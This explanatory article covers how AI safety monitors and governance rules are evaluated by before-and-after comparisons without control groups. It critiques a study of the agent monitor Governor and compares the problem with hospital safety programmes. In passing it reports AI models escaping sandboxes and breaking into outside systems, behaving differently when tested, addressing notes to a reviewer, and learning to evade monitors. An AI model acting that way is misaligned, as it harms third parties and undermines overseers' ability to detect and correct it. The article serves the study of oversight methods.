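# Before-and-after evaluation of AI safety measures without a control group

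## What is a before-and-after study without a control group?

In a before-and-after study, an evaluator measures an outcome in a system or organisation before and after a change. In AI safety, the outcome is usually a count of incidents, and the change is a safety measure such as a monitor or an approval rule. Better evaluations add a control group of comparable systems or organisations that went without the safety measure over the same period. Many evaluations of AI safety measures have no control group, so the evaluator must judge how much of the difference between the two results the safety measure produced.

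Anthropic published a result of this kind on 12 October 2026. Rival developers had been extracting the written reasoning of its Claude models to train their own, and the company had added safeguards to prevent this. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens (fragments of text) these rivals obtain is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three parts to the safeguards: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a classifier that blocks extraction attempts, and bans, usage caps and charges for persistent abusers. A fall that large is hard to attribute to ordinary fluctuation. However, Anthropic could count only the extraction it recognised, and the figure doesn't show which of the safeguards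 caused the fall.

Measures evaluated this way include monitoring tools and governance tools. A monitoring tool is software that watches a running AI system and records, flags or blocks what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the common forms: inspecting inputs for attacks, filtering outputs, and reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) for signs of harmful plans. OpenAI runs such a tool on its own research. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible concerns to automated investigators, which check the model's actions for data theft, unauthorised access and similar behaviour.

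A governance tool acts on people and organisations through a rule, review or reporting duty that determines who may do what, and when. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a tool that requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Governance tools tend to be harder to evaluate because they act through many separate decisions, often with no clear date when they began to have an effect. Monitoring tools are difficult to evaluate for a different reason, because they often produce the counts used to judge them.

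### The design in symbols

Evaluators still use the vocabulary that Campbell and Stanley (1963), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, set out for research on teaching. They wrote O for an observation and X for the treatment under test, with time running from left to right. A before-and-after study without a control group is then

O1 X O2

Campbell and Stanley classed this design as pre-experimental. What they called a true experiment has a second group that does not get X, and random assignment to the two groups. O1 X O2 has neither, so nothing in the design rules out other explanations of a difference between O1 and O2. They presented it as a "bad example", but thought it better than observing only once, after the treatment, and worth doing where nothing better is possible.

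They made an exception for physics laboratories, where the same design is often acceptable because the experimenter can seal the apparatus off from everything except X. So the weakness lies in the setting as much as in the design. A commercial AI service is a very open setting. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that changing users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models, and the same changes complicate a comparison between March and May.

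### The counterfactual

To work out a measure's effect, an evaluator needs to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the later period without the measure. The World Bank's *Impact evaluation in practice*, a handbook for people who assess development programmes, defines the effect of a programme as the outcome with it minus the outcome that the same participants would have had without it. The evaluator can measure the first outcome but has to estimate the second, because it never happened.

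A before-and-after study uses O1, the outcome before the measure was introduced, as its estimate of what the outcome would have been without the measure. The handbook calls this a "counterfeit" counterfactual and illustrates it with rice farmers who receive small loans to buy fertiliser. Their average yield rises from 1,000 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare, so the study's estimate is that the loans added 100. That estimate is too low if there was a drought in the later year, because yields would have fallen below 1,000 without the loans. It is too high if the later year had unusually good rain. People tend to forget that the error can run in either direction, and assume that a weak design always makes the measure look more effective than it is.

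AI safeguards also make the counterfactual harder to observe. OpenAI points out that once a safeguard blocks an action, developers learn less about how the model would have behaved without the safeguard.

A little algebra shows what the gap between O1 and O2 contains. Let B be the number of incidents that occurred before the measure, A the number that occurred after it, and C the counterfactual number for the later period. The true change, A − B, splits into (A − C) + (C − B). The records are not perfect either, so O1 = B + m1 and O2 = A + m2, where m1 and m2 are the measurement errors in each period. Subtracting gives

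O2 − O1 = (A − C) + (C − B) + (m2 − m1)

The observed difference is the effect of the safety measure, plus whatever would have changed anyway, plus any change in how the outcome was measured. Only this total can be observed.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent for the same number of sessions in March and in May, and in April it installs a monitor and switches to a better-behaved model. In March 100 incidents occur and staff record 80 of them. In May 60 occur and staff, now with the monitor's help, record 57. The company reports a fall from 80 to 57, or 29%. Suppose also that 70 incidents would have occurred in May without the monitor. The monitor then prevented 10, and the new model accounts for a fall of 30. The measurement error went from −20 to −3, which adds 17 to the recorded count. Together these changes give the reported fall: −10 − 30 + 17 = −23. The monitor prevented 10 incidents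 out of 70, or 14%, about half the 29% that a reader of the report would credit to it.

The company, of course, knows only the 80 and the 57. Those two figures fit a good monitor, a useless one and a harmful one equally well:

| Incidents in May without the monitor | Effect of the monitor | Change that would have come anyway | Change in measurement | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −40 | 0 | +17 | −23 |
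| 70 | −10 | −30 | +17 | −23 |
| 60 | 0 | −40 | +17 | −23 |
| 50 | +10 | −50 | +17 | −23 |

Statistical significance does not help to choose between the rows. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compares security incidents in 15 organisations over the six months before and the six months after they changed their security controls. Incidents fell by 35% on average (paired test, p < 0.001). This is good evidence that the fall was more than chance variation, but it is no evidence about the cause. The study recorded the date of every control change, so we know when X happened, but something else could still have happened at the same time.

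### Rival explanations

Campbell and Stanley sorted the things that can imitate an effect into classes, which they treated as threats to validity. Six of them matter here:

- History, an event other than X between the two observations: the developer releases a new model in the same week as the monitor.
- Maturation, change that comes with the passing of time: users learn which tasks an agent botches and stop giving it those tasks.
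- Testing, an effect of the first measurement itself: an audit of last quarter's incidents makes engineers careful before the tool arrives.
- Instrumentation, a change in the measuring device or in the standard: reviewers start to log near misses that they used to ignore.
- Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme reading to be followed by a more ordinary one: a company buys a tool after its worst month, and a normal month follows.
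- Loss of subjects, the absence at O2 of some of those present at O1: the customers with the riskiest projects leave, and the incident count falls with them.

Outside events, or "history", can overwhelm the effect a study is trying to measure. Campbell and Stanley cite a 1940 classroom experiment on how reading Nazi propaganda changed students' attitudes. France fell while the students were reading it, which could also have changed their attitudes.

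Because of maturation, early before-and-after studies of psychotherapy could not show whether it worked. The textbook chapter *One-Group Designs* recounts that in 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck reviewed 24 such studies, in which about two thirds of patients had improved. He then found from hospital and insurance records that similar patients without therapy had recovered at about the same rate. This meant only that nobody had yet shown therapy to work. By 1980 researchers had run hundreds of randomised experiments, and a review of them found that about 80% of treated participants improved more than the average untreated one. Therapy did work, but it would have been as wrong to treat the 24 studies as proof of that as to treat them as proof of failure.

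The testing threat takes an unusual form with AI because the model may notice that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming, roughly reasoning about what a test is meant to check, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. A study of these models that took O1 from a test and O2 from real use would therefore have shown an improvement even without a safety measure.

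Instrumentation is probably the most awkward threat when evaluating monitoring tools, because a new monitor changes what people notice. Even without a new monitor, the definition of an incident can change. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes near harm, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development counts only harm that happened. A company that moves from the narrower definition to the broader one between O1 and O2 will record more incidents from identical behaviour. Automated monitors also miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

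Campbell and Stanley marked history, maturation, testing and instrumentation as definite weaknesses of the O1 X O2 design. They gave regression to the mean a question mark, because it biases the result only when someone chose the group or the moment for being extreme. They considered loss of subjects under control, since the same pupils sit both tests. An AI service seldom meets that condition, because the people who use it in May, and the work they bring, differ from those in March. Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, ask anyone who reports such a comparison to publish at least the trend in outcomes before launch and any change in who is in the population. Neither takes much work to report, and a reader who has both can often see at once whether the headline figure is plausible.

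### Internal and external validity

All of these threats concern internal validity, which is whether X made a difference in this instance. External validity concerns which other populations, settings and versions of the treatment the effect would hold for. Campbell and Stanley regarded internal validity as the minimum needed to interpret a result at all. They also warned that increasing one kind of validity often reduces the other. For example, isolating a system from outside events makes the cause of a change clearer, but it also makes the system less like the ones people use.

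A study can show that a measure worked in one setting without showing that it would work elsewhere. If OpenAI proved that a monitor had halved incidents among its own staff, a hospital or a bank would still have little idea what to expect from it. OpenAI says that its internal findings reflect its researchers' workflows and may not carry over to other settings.

Wilder and Zhou argue that a small first deployment, or pilot, is good for finding out whether a system is feasible and what goes wrong in practice, but that its data are typically unsuitable for firm conclusions about effectiveness. A pilot is meant to let the team adjust the tool and the outcomes it measures along the way, so the tool in use at the end may differ from the one introduced at the start.

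### Why AI safety measures so often get this treatment

Urgency is one reason some studies lack a control group. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes several changes OpenAI made at once in response. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, tightened isolation and network restrictions, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. By October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring covered all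 frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of the coding agent Codex.

Leaving half of those runs unmonitored to create a control group would have been hard to defend. But no unmonitored runs of that kind remain for comparison, and the monitoring was introduced at the same time as the new isolation and network rules, so any of these changes could explain a later fall in incidents.

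There is also no closely matched organisation to use as a comparison, because only a few companies train models at the frontier, and they differ in their models, users and existing safeguards. A company can randomly assign some measures, such as a monitor that can run on only some sessions, but not a rule that binds everyone. Wilder and Zhou explain that when a system operates on a whole group, researchers have to randomise several groups, and a single partner organisation may consist of only one. Some partners also consider randomisation inappropriate. Wilder and Zhou say that in such cases researchers often compare outcomes before and after launch instead.

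The incidents that people most want to prevent are also rare, and OpenAI acknowledges that detecting rare failures may take prolonged observation. Suppose a company did split its traffic into equal halves, and expected four serious incidents a year in the half without a monitor and two in the half with one. It would need about 68 incidents in total to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At six incidents a year, that would take more than eleven years, and by then neither the model nor the monitor would still be in use.

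Better evidence is rarely available from other sources. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) catalogues the measures that organisations propose or use but doesn't evaluate how well they work. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) notes that existing research lacks quantitative evidence on whether internal monitoring is even correlated with better compliance. For many tools, the only figure available is probably the company's own before-and-after comparison.

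## What does one look like for an AI safety tool?

Sidi Deng's 2026 study of Governor is a useful example because Deng published enough detail for readers to check most of the results. Governor monitors an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling tools such as a file reader or a web search. When the agent seems to be going wrong, Governor adds a warning to the model's input. Deng measured task success, not harm. An agent that finished its task but deleted the wrong folder on the way could still count as a success, so the study can't show whether Governor makes an agent safer. The study is still relevant because many safety monitors work in much the same way, and companies often evaluate them with the same design.

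### How Governor works

Governor labels each of the agent's steps with one of four letters: X for exploring (reading files, searching the web), E for executing (writing or changing something), P for planning and V for verifying. After every tool call, it checks the sequence of letters against a short list of rules. The x_brake rule fires after twelve exploration steps in a row. Other rules fire when the agent has executed three steps without verifying any of them, when its last five steps are all of the same kind, or when it goes back to planning in the second half of a task.

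When a rule fires, Governor typically adds 50 to 100 tokens of advice. The x_brake advice is to stop, re-analyse the problem and try a completely different approach. The agent can ignore it, because Governor doesn't block anything.

Deng derived the seven rules from 92 task records that predate Governor and revised some of the rules as more data came in, for example raising the x_brake threshold from eight steps to twelve. The treatment, X in Campbell and Stanley's O1 X O2 notation, may therefore have been a series of slightly different tools.

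### The headline result

Deng tested Governor on one system, DunCrew, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The before period has 101 task records, from 27 to 30 March 2026. Governor went live on 31 March, and the after period has 246 records, up to 3 April. Deng kept the system's prompt unchanged throughout. The success rate rose from 88.1% to 94.3%, and average token use fell by 44%.

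| Tasks | Number | Failures | Success | Mean tokens | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Governor | 101 | 12 | 88.1% | 275,000 | 22.2 |
| After Governor | 246 | 14 | 94.3% | 154,000 | 14.0 |
| After, at least one rule fired | 193 | 7 | 96.4% | 179,000 | 16.3 |
| After, no rule fired | 53 | 7 | 86.8% | 65,000 | 5.6 |

The percentages correspond to 89 successes out of 101 and 232 out of 246, a difference of 6.2 percentage points. A simple 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to +13.1 points, so the data are consistent with a large improvement, a small one or none. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better, gives p = 0.07, while a plain chi-square test gives p = 0.047, so whether the result counts as significant depends on the test.

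Governor's rules are held to a stricter standard than its headline comparison. One of its components periodically checks whether each rule is helping, using a chi-square test with Yates's correction (an adjustment for small samples) and a cut-off of 3.84. The headline comparison scores 3.12 on that test, which is below the cut-off.

At the later failure rate, the before period would have had about six failures instead of twelve, so the improvement in success amounts to a difference of about six tasks in four days. These calculations also assume that tasks fail independently. If one broken website or badly worded request, repeated a few times, caused several of the twelve failures, the true uncertainty is larger.

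### Were the tasks comparable?

Both periods lasted four days, so the system went from about 25 tasks a day to about 62. Elsewhere Deng puts a single user's rate at about ten a day. Because use more than doubled, the mix of tasks probably changed too. Somebody may have started giving the agent lots of small jobs, or a new user may have brought different work. Easier tasks would raise the success rate and lower token use even if Governor had no effect.

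The average number of steps fell by 37%, while tokens per step fell only from about 12,400 to 11,000, so most of the fall in tokens came from the drop in steps. Governor should reduce the number of steps if it cuts short pointless exploration, but simpler tasks would also reduce it.

Still, the fall in tokens is harder to dismiss than the rise in success. Without the 53 mostly short tasks in which no rule fired, the remaining 193 used 35% fewer tokens than the tasks before Governor. Even if the before period contained no short tasks, a change in the mix could explain that difference only if the longer tasks had also become less demanding.

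The reported lengths are also inconsistent. In a separate comparison, Deng gives a mean of 7.1 steps for the 26 failed tasks and 8.8 for the 321 successful ones, which makes an overall mean of 8.7. But the means of 22.2 before Governor and 14.0 after it make an overall mean of 16.4 for the same 347 tasks. The two overall means should match, so either at least one set of figures is wrong or the steps were counted differently. Any conclusion that depends on the exact lengths is unreliable until someone explains the discrepancy.

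### Comparing tasks by whether a rule fired

In the after period, tasks in which a rule fired succeeded 96.4% of the time, against 86.8% for the rest. Deng presents this as a sign that the interventions are associated with good outcomes. x_brake had the best figures, with 98.6% success in the 146 tasks where it fired, and Deng credits it with most of Governor's benefit.

This comparison is misleading because a task has to last a while before most of the rules can fire. At its current threshold, x_brake can't fire before the twelfth step, so a task that fails on its third step is always counted in the group without x_brake, however well the rule works. Deng notes that the tasks in which no rule fired were mostly short and that their failures came in the first few steps, before any rule's condition was met, which is enough to explain the gap.

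To see how large the distortion can be, imagine a rule that fires at step twelve and does nothing. Out of 100 tasks, 30 end before step twelve, and 4 of those fail. The other 70 reach step twelve, and 2 of them fail. Tasks where the rule fired succeed 97% of the time and tasks where it didn't succeed 87% of the time, almost exactly Governor's figures.

Long tasks did tend to succeed in DunCrew, where Deng reports 97.4% success for tasks of more than 15 steps. Some of those tasks had received a warning, so this isn't a clean baseline, but the breakdown by rule is consistent with it. Only 2 of the 146 tasks with x_brake failed. The other 5 failures were among the 47 tasks where only other rules fired, which had a success rate of 89%, close to the 88% before Governor existed.

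Governor may even have had a rule that did nothing. The rule step_fuse was meant to end any task that reached twelve steps. Deng lists it as disabled, but also lists 43 tasks for it, all of them successful. It is unclear whether it was ever live:

- Deng writes that Governor's testing component found the rule to be hurting performance, so it must have run at some point. But no test could have found harm in 43 successes out of 43.
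- The 43 tasks used 305,000 tokens on average, about twice the average for the after period. Tasks that a rule had cut short should have used fewer.
- Twelve exploration steps in a row make a task at least twelve steps long. With x_brake at its current threshold, step_fuse should have fired at least as often as x_brake did, in 146 tasks rather than 43.

The most likely explanation is that Governor logged step_fuse's condition for part of the period without ending any tasks, although the published account doesn't include enough information to confirm this. If so, the rule had a perfect record even though it had no effect.

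### The same error in medicine

Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. Yang, Burgess and Schooling (2025), in *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs*, explain it with the question of whether winning a Nobel Prize makes scientists live longer. Years can pass between a discovery and the prize, and a scientist who dies in those years never wins. If a study counts survival from the date of the discovery, it credits the winners with years they had to survive in order to win. Counting from the prize doesn't fully solve the problem, because the people who lived long enough to win may have been healthier to begin with.

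The bias can make a treatment with no clear benefit look impressive. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time included, the hazard ratio (the rate of the bad outcome with the treatment divided by the rate without it) was 0.56, which looks like a 44% reduction. When the researchers structured the same analysis like a randomised trial, the ratio was 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which agreed with the real trial. The paper also cites a review of 200 observational drug studies, more than 75% of which had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points.

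For AI agents, the error can go in either direction. Deng also applied the four-letter coding to 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent that didn't have Governor. Failed runs averaged 30.1 steps, compared with 16.0 for successful runs. The longest unbroken stretch of exploration averaged 11.0 steps in failed runs and 4.8 in successful ones. A rule like x_brake would have fired mostly in runs that were already failing, so comparing runs where it fired with runs where it didn't would have made the same advice look harmful.

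The relation between run length and success also depends on what a researcher holds constant. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6. Hard tasks take more steps and fail more often, which produces the first pattern. Results for any rule that fires late in a task will reflect these relations, whether or not its advice helps.

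### A fairer comparison

Companies that run online experiments have the same problem when a new feature affects only some users. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) compares people in the treatment group who triggered the feature with people in the control group who would have triggered it. This requires software that can identify when someone without the feature would have triggered it. In *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024), a shopping site's system computes both the old and the new ranking of product images in the background and checks whether they differ.

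Deng could do something similar with existing records by running the final rules over the 101 earlier tasks to find where each rule would first have fired. Deng could then compare the tasks in which a rule would have fired with later tasks in which the same rule fired. This would remove the advantage that comes from surviving long enough to trigger a rule. It would still compare March with April, so a change in the mix of tasks could distort the result.

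Governor tries to estimate a counterfactual while it runs. For each intervention, it looks up how often earlier tasks in a similar state succeeded without one. But a fixed rule fires every time its condition is met, so once the rule is on, every new task in that state gets the warning. The comparison then has to rely on older tasks or on tasks that were different in some way.

The cleanest solution is to run the same task with and without the intervention from the same point. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, did this with an agent that performs simulated household tasks through text. They sometimes gave the agent outdated information, then split the run into two branches. In one, the agent looked at its surroundings again, and in the other it carried on. In the 106 tasks with outdated information, the extra look turned 17 failures into successes and 10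 successes into failures. When the information was correct, the numbers were 2 and 6. As Xiao and colleagues point out, a high success rate after an intervention means little when many of those runs would have succeeded anyway.

Another of their results is relevant to x_brake. They asked the agent to replan without giving it any new information, which is roughly what the x_brake warning does. When the agent's information was correct, this lowered success by 14.9 percentage points across 67 tasks. The figure doesn't carry over to DunCrew, because the model and tasks were different and the request came at a set point rather than after a long bout of exploration. But it shows that this kind of advice can do harm, and it's impossible to tell from x_brake's 98.6% success rate how many tasks the warning rescued or ruined.

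### The limitations Deng states

Deng acknowledges the main weakness, that this is a before-and-after deployment study rather than a randomised controlled trial, and lists three other possible explanations for the results: a shift in the tasks, users changing their behaviour, and unrelated improvements to the system. Deng adds that all the Governor data come from one system, that 347 records are too few for some of the analyses, and that a randomised test would give stronger evidence. Deng is less careful in the summary and conclusion, which state that Governor "achieves" the higher success rate and the lower token use.

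Deng also gives one analysis the misleading label "controlled comparison." It is meant to compare DunCrew's built-in error recovery, called Reflexion, with and without Governor, but it appears to repeat the before-and-after comparison, with no control group. Reported success is 89.6% with Reflexion alone and 94.3% with both. The success rate and token use given for both together are identical to those for the entire after period, although Reflexion ran in only 47% of the 347 tasks.

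Freezing the prompt sensibly removed one obvious source of unrelated improvement, but other parts of the system could still change. ecosyste.ms' *DunCrew* (2026), a copy of the project's documentation from two days before the first task record, lists memories and repair hints that DunCrew builds up as people use it. The agent could therefore have improved between March and April even without Governor.

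## What else changed while the tool was being introduced?

Deng kept DunCrew's prompt fixed while Governor went live, but most organisations keep much less fixed. A concurrent change is anything other than the safety measure that changes between the two periods and could affect the outcome. Its effect gets mixed up with the measure's, which statisticians call confounding. Wilder and Zhou consider confounding the main threat to before-and-after comparisons of deployed AI systems. The problem is worst when a measure follows a bad spell, because the organisation is then changing many other things too.

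### Anthropic's changes in August 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an outside company's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had made at least six changes:

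| Change | How it could reduce later incidents |
|---|---|
| Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Fewer runs in which an incident could occur |
| Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and kept some paused for longer | Less training, and a safer mix in what continued |
| Added a live classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person | Attempts fail before they do harm |
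| Moved high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation | Fewer ways out |
| Extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents | Staff find and fix problems sooner |
| Asked outside testers to cut internet access by default, check the set-up before each test and tell the model what is off limits | Fewer open connections, and less chance that a model mistakes a real system for a simulated one |

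Other changes had begun earlier. In early April, Anthropic started moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and most teams had met their targets by early summer. Also in April, it stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month so that staff could repair them, and flagged more than 10% of those in use as faulty. These earlier changes could still affect results after the July disclosures, because a model trained on the repaired environments may take months to reach outside testers. An evaluator who listed only the August changes would miss them.

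If incidents of this kind became rarer in the autumn, anything in the table or the work done in spring could explain it. The details of the July incidents narrow the list a little. Stronger isolation of Anthropic's own sandboxes wouldn't have stopped them, because the models didn't have to break out of anything.

The stronger isolation may still be worth having, but its benefit is unlikely to appear in incident counts. Anthropic searched the transcripts of its recent internal evaluations and found that models had exploited some configuration mistakes. It found no case of a model breaking out of the company's sandbox software, so the number of recorded breakouts was already zero and can't fall.

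### The package and its parts

When several changes are introduced together, a before-and-after study can help show whether the whole package reduced incidents, but only if nothing important changed outside the package. It can't show whether one particular part, such as a classifier, reduced them. A company deciding whether to resume testing mostly needs to know the effect of the whole package, but another company deciding whether to pay for a similar classifier needs to know the effect of the classifier alone.

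The following invented figures show why the second question is so hard:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Runs with an accidental internet connection | 2% | 0.5% |
| Of those, runs in which the model attacks a real system | 5% | 4% |
| Attacks that the classifier stops | 0% | 50% |
| Expected incidents | 10 | 0.8 |

Incidents fall by 92%, from ten to 0.8. The classifier would have prevented five of the ten if the company had added nothing else, but when added last it prevents only 0.8 of the remaining 1.6. Both figures are correct because the classifier stops half of the attacks either way, and the number of attacks depends on the other measures.

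The separate contributions can't be added together either. Better configuration alone would have prevented 7.5 of the ten incidents and the classifier alone five, a total of 12.5, which is more than there were to prevent. The supplier of each measure could honestly claim its own figure, but a buyer who added the two would be badly misled.

To isolate the effect of one part, researchers need a comparison in which only that part differs. Anthropic ran one for its training environments by deliberately training a model comparable to its Opus series on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations based partly on that summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other simulated systems. Before this training, the same model didn't behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

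The experiment makes it plausible that the repairs in April helped, but it doesn't show how much, because all 80 of its environments were faulty, a far higher proportion than in normal training. Anthropic thinks its work in the spring is a major reason its production models are unlikely to show the more dangerous behaviour, but that claim is stronger than the experiment supports.

### New models, new work and new habits

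Many concurrent changes have nothing to do with safety, and with AI tools the most common is probably a new model version. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes a plugin at Yahoo that gives coding assistants 87 packages of company knowledge, including security and compliance rules. In May 2026, Bakal surveyed 67 engineers, 40 of them active users. About two thirds of the active users who answered the question agreed that the plugin helps them follow company policy on the first try. But half of the active users had also received a more capable model during the survey period, and about a third had recently started work on an unfamiliar codebase.

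Bakal acknowledges both changes and argues that the effects are larger than either alone would plausibly produce. This isn't convincing, because the effect sizes measure how far the average answer was from the neutral point of a five-point scale, and nobody knows what engineers with the new model and no plugin would have answered. The two changes could also have acted together. Comparing active users who got the new model with those who didn't would be a more direct check, but with about 20 people in each group it would detect only a large difference.

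A change in workload can lower the overall incident rate even if no single task becomes safer, and this may have improved Governor's figures. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs are ordinary and cause one incident per 10,000, while the other 10% are high-risk and cause 20 per 10,000. The overall rate is 2.9 per 10,000. If the company pauses the high-risk runs, the rate falls to 1, a drop of about two thirds. Dividing incidents by the number of runs doesn't correct for this, because the remaining runs are less risky on average. Anthropic's pause on higher-risk training environments could have the same effect on its figures.

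Staff also learn while a tool is being introduced. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Reviewers who dismiss fewer real problems will get better results from the same monitor. If a company installed a new monitor in the same month, this improvement would look like an effect of the new monitor.

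Outside news can affect a whole industry at once. OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to conduct its own search, and Anthropic then encouraged other developers to do the same. If a developer introduced a monitor that August, its engineers were reading about escaped models at the time and were probably checking their configurations more carefully than in June.

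### Reactions to being watched

People often behave differently when they know someone is observing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Whether this is a concurrent change or part of the measure's effect depends on what people are reacting to. If engineers stop giving agents risky permissions because a monitor would flag them, the monitor is working as a deterrent. But if they stop because managers are reviewing the trial every week, the improvement may end when the reviews do.

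In September, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to its transcripts and employees for an independent investigation that would initially last eight weeks. Employees who know that outsiders may read their test records have good reason to be careful, with or without a new tool.

Attackers also adapt while a tool is being introduced. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how malicious use of Claude changed after the company's 2025 reports, while the company was using what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards. A good filter can look useless if attackers improved over the same period. If they moved to another company's model instead, the company records fewer incidents, which can make even a mediocre filter look excellent, though the harm may simply happen elsewhere.

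Models can also learn to behave differently for an observer. In February 2026, during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments. Some training tasks had mentioned a reviewer, and the model had carried the habit over to tasks that didn't mention one. Anthropic discarded three days of training as a result.

If a model is rewarded during training for bad behaviour that the monitor misses, it learns to evade the monitor. Anthropic modified its new classifier for training environments to avoid encouraging this. If such a modification fails, recorded incidents may decrease while the model's behaviour gets worse.

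### How much background change can explain

The best evidence comes from hospitals, because some evaluations of their safety programmes included hospitals that were not taking part. One example is the Safer Patients Initiative, which the Health Foundation ran in British hospitals. *Large scale organisational intervention to improve patient safety in four UK hospitals* (2011) compares the four hospitals in the initiative's first phase with 18 controls. *Multiple component patient safety intervention in English hospitals* (2011), by Benning, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, compares nine hospitals from the second phase with nine matched controls.

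| Outcome | Programme hospitals | Control hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: staff recorded the patient's breathing rate | 37% → 78% | 40% → 69% |
| Phase 1: staff scored the severity of pneumonia | 2% → 9% | 2% → 23% |
| Phase 2: staff scored the severity of pneumonia | 2.0% → 41.7% | 1.9% → 21.4% |
| Phase 2: deaths among high-risk medical patients | 10.3% → 6.1% | 17.3% → 21.4% |

In the first phase, the recording of breathing rates rose by 41 percentage points in the programme hospitals, and an evaluator without controls would have credited the programme with the whole rise. But the rate also rose by 29 points in control hospitals, which didn't have the programme. That leaves about 12 points, so roughly 70% of the apparent effect was background change. In the same phase, the programme hospitals more than quadrupled their rate of pneumonia scoring but improved less than the controls.

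In the second phase, Benning and colleagues found that hospitals used much more soap and hand rub and had far fewer infections with two common hospital bacteria, but the changes were similar in the programme and control groups. The gap in pneumonia scoring wasn't statistically significant, although it looks large, and it is based on only 50 to 60 patients per group in each period. Benning and colleagues thought that national safety policies, some of them similar to the programme, probably explained the general improvement, and that they might have reached a different conclusion without controls.

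The death rates show that a control group can also mislead. The trends differed significantly between the two groups (P = 0.043), but reviewers judged fewer than 8% of the deaths avoidable, so Benning and colleagues concluded that changes in avoidable deaths couldn't explain the difference.

A second programme, Matching Michigan, tried to reproduce an American success in preventing bloodstream infections from central venous catheters, tubes placed in large veins. Bion, Richardson and colleagues report in *‘Matching Michigan’* (2013) that the rate in English adult intensive care units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days over 20 months. Infection Control Today reported that the units had cut infections by more than 60%.

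The units had joined in four groups at different times, so the evaluators could see what happened to those still waiting. Bion and colleagues found that infections didn't fall faster after units received the training. The programme didn't target infections that patients had caught before they reached intensive care, but those fell in parallel. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues add in *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) that each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after the training.

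English hospitals had been working on the problem for years. A 2006 law had given inspectors new powers, and nearly all of the programme's technical advice had been government policy since 2007. Dixon-Woods and colleagues studied 17 participating units closely and found that the programme had transformed one and boosted existing efforts in five, while 11 had changed little. The programme therefore made a difference in some units, but we can tell almost nothing about how much from the national fall.

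The original Michigan project also had no control group, but its result has held up better. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomised trial in which hospitals using that programme improved faster than the background trend. The American units had started at 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter days, about twice the English rate, and the checklist was new to them. Both programmes ended with a rate of about 1.4 or 1.5, but they contributed very different amounts to the decline.

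Medical emergency teams, which ward staff can call when a patient deteriorates, also did well in uncontrolled studies. *Rapid response systems in acute hospital care* cites one in which cardiac arrests fell by 65% and hospital deaths by 25%. The MERIT study investigators then randomised 23 Australian hospitals, 12 to introduce a team and 11 to continue as before, and reported the results in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (2005). The combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions was 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without them (p = 0.64). Across the two groups combined, cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell from their earlier levels.

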